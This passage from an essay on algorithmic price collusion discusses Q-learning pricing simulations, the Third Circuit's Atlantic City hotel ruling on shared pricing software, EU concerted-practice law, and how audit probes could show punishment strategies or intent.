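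Den Boer and colleagues also ask whether Q-learning is an optimal choice of algorithm, which bears on what a firm could have intended by choosing it. At a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1 percent of what the firm is trying to maximise, but the algorithms need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. A firm that wanted collusive profits and understood this would not pick Q-learning to get them.

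They then let Q-learning compete with Exp3, a standard algorithm that gradually shifts towards prices that have earned more and has a performance guarantee against any rival. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning firms each had a profit gain of 0.49, averaged over time with later profits discounted. A firm that switched to Exp3 raised its own gain to 0.62 and reduced its rival's to 0.26. But Q-learning's probability of exploring never fell below 71 percent in the 84,516 periods they counted. Exp3 was mostly beating a firm that priced at random, so the comparison is weak evidence about policies that a firm trains first and then freezes.

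Training in advance would also remove the problem of the 165 periods. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because a firm can learn what its customers will pay only from its customers.

### Agreement in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US cartel law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read all three words as requiring an agreement. The Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by recognising their shared interests, is "not in itself unlawful". The defendants' state of mind matters in a civil price-fixing case because an agreement requires, in a common formula, "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", but plaintiffs do not have to prove that anyone wished to harm customers. Criminal cases also require proof of intent, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. U.S. Gypsum*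 (1978).

Direct proof of an agreement is rare, so plaintiffs usually begin with parallel conduct, such as prices that rise together. Because competitors can act alike for independent reasons, plaintiffs also need "plus factors" that point to an agreement. The usual ones are a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances.

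The most important recent decision is the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, issued on July 29, 2026. Hotel guests sued a group of Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, which supplies their pricing software, Rainmaker. They allege that each hotel continuously sent the software its confidential prices and occupancy, that the software used the pooled data to recommend prices to all of them, and that the hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. A hotel needed special permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so. According to the complaint, the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them.

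A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed, relying on the complaint as a whole. It gave particular weight to the exchange of confidential data and to the allegation that each hotel knew what the others were sending and knew that the others had the same knowledge. The court also found it significant that the hotels did not cut prices to fill rooms, even though their guests gamble and gambling brings in most of the revenue.

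The court decided only that the case may continue. It assumed the allegations were true, made no finding about how the software works, and noted that the plaintiffs will face a higher burden later. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels and Cendyn, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case in April 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging that such claims can survive only if they allege that competitors pooled confidential data.

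Enforcement has also focused on data. Hovenkamp's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* describes a July 2026 settlement between the Justice Department and the property manager Willow Bridge that covers information exchanges as well as price fixing.

The two firms in the standard model share no software supplier, send each other no data and know nothing about each other's algorithms. Even if both policies meet the definition of intention, neither firm's table records what the other firm knows, so the model has nothing equivalent to the mutual understanding alleged in the Atlantic City case. The Third Circuit's decision does not make the firms' high prices unlawful.

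Evidence of punishment could even help a defendant, because conduct that economists count as genuine collusion can look to a US court like lawful interdependence. The Third Circuit explains that in a market with few sellers, a firm may hesitate to cut its price because rivals would notice and follow, so prices can stay high without an agreement. An auditor who shows that rivals' policies respond to cuts with low prices gives the defendant this explanation. If the audit instead shows that cuts would have been profitable, the firm acted against its own interest by not making them, which is a plus factor. The threat of punishment doesn't automatically excuse a firm, though, because the court asks what would be rational in a competitive market.

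Showing that a price cut would have been profitable does not prove an agreement. The Third Circuit wrote that it could think of no explanation other than collusion for the hotels' failure to cut prices. But in simulations, many learned policies charge high prices because they never learned in training that a cut would be profitable. Another possible explanation is that the software maximised room revenue and ignored the casino. Experts with access to Rainmaker could test both explanations.

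Plaintiffs could also test the central allegation about data without forcing a price cut. They would change one hotel's confidential occupancy figures, keep every other input the same, and see whether the software recommends a different price to another hotel. If it does, the recommendation depends on a competitor's confidential data. This test needs no model of demand or stand-in for a rival. The Third Circuit held that plaintiffs don't have to explain how the algorithm works before they have had a chance to examine it, so such tests would come at the next stage.

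### Concerted practices in EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. But the Court of Justice has held since *Suiker Unie* (1975) that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do and are likely to do, as long as there is no direct or indirect contact between them that influences their conduct. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court added that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. If two algorithms learned separately to react to each other's public prices, that is another plausible explanation.

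As in the United States, the legal analysis changes when firms share a system. In *Eturas* (2016), travel agencies used the same booking platform, whose operator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.

Intent has a smaller role, because an authority may consider it when deciding whether firms aimed to restrict competition but does not have to prove it. The authority can fine a firm for negligent as well as intentional conduct. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under its owner's control, so a firm cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. However, an infringement still requires an agreement or a concerted practice. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla,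 2026) examines the gap this requirement leaves for self-learning algorithms.

### How much weight a probe could carry

How strongly a test result supports punishment depends on how much more often it occurs when the policies punish than when they don't. After a forced price cut, a forgiving punishment strategy always returns to its old prices, but so did pairs of random tables in 70 percent of trials. If an auditor had thought punishment and random tables equally likely, seeing prices recover should raise the probability of punishment only from 50 to 59 percent. Random tables are an easy alternative to rule out. Trained policies whose high prices had some cause other than punishment would probably recover more often, which would make recovery even weaker evidence of punishment.

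The two best-response calculations provide much stronger evidence. If neither firm can gain from any plan when its rival is free to reply, but both could gain if the rival's later prices were fixed, then the high prices are optimal because of the replies. A large gain from the best plan when the rival can reply, such as the 2026 audit found, is equally strong evidence that the replies don't make the high prices optimal.

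A court would also want to know how often the method is wrong. US federal judges consider a technique's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. To estimate this rate, auditors would have to run the test on many policies they had built to punish and many they had built not to, in markets like the one in dispute. Tran and Yu checked their test on a model they had told to punish, but nobody has published error rates for a commercial market.

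Evidence about what the staff intended has to come mostly from other sources, such as emails, instructions to the software, or the way they set it up. Den Boer and colleagues point to the range of prices. Two firms that price at random on the standard grid earn more than under competition, but on a grid centred on the Nash price they would earn 22 percent less. Den Boer and colleagues argue that firms that don't already know the demand have no obvious reason to learn on a range shifted upwards, except that they want high prices. A firm might reply that it took the range from its past prices, which an auditor can check.

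In the 2026 version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues add that the simulated competitors use the same algorithm with the same settings and price grid, and start at the same moment. They think this much synchronisation in a real market would suggest an explicit cartel agreement. A common supplier could also explain it, so investigators would have to find out whether the firms chose the supplier together. Harrington has developed a separate test for that question. According to Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, he shows that if firms have agreed to adopt the same outside algorithm, its prices will be higher the more firms adopt it, and adopters will on average charge more than other firms.

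A probe bears most directly on human intent when the firm ran it or received the results. Suppose a firm's engineers force a price cut before launch and see the policy respond with a price war that makes the cut unprofitable. If the firm uses the policy anyway, it cannot claim that the behaviour was a surprise. Using the policy with this knowledge comes close to what Ashton calls oblique intent, but knowing what one's own software will do is not an agreement with a competitor.
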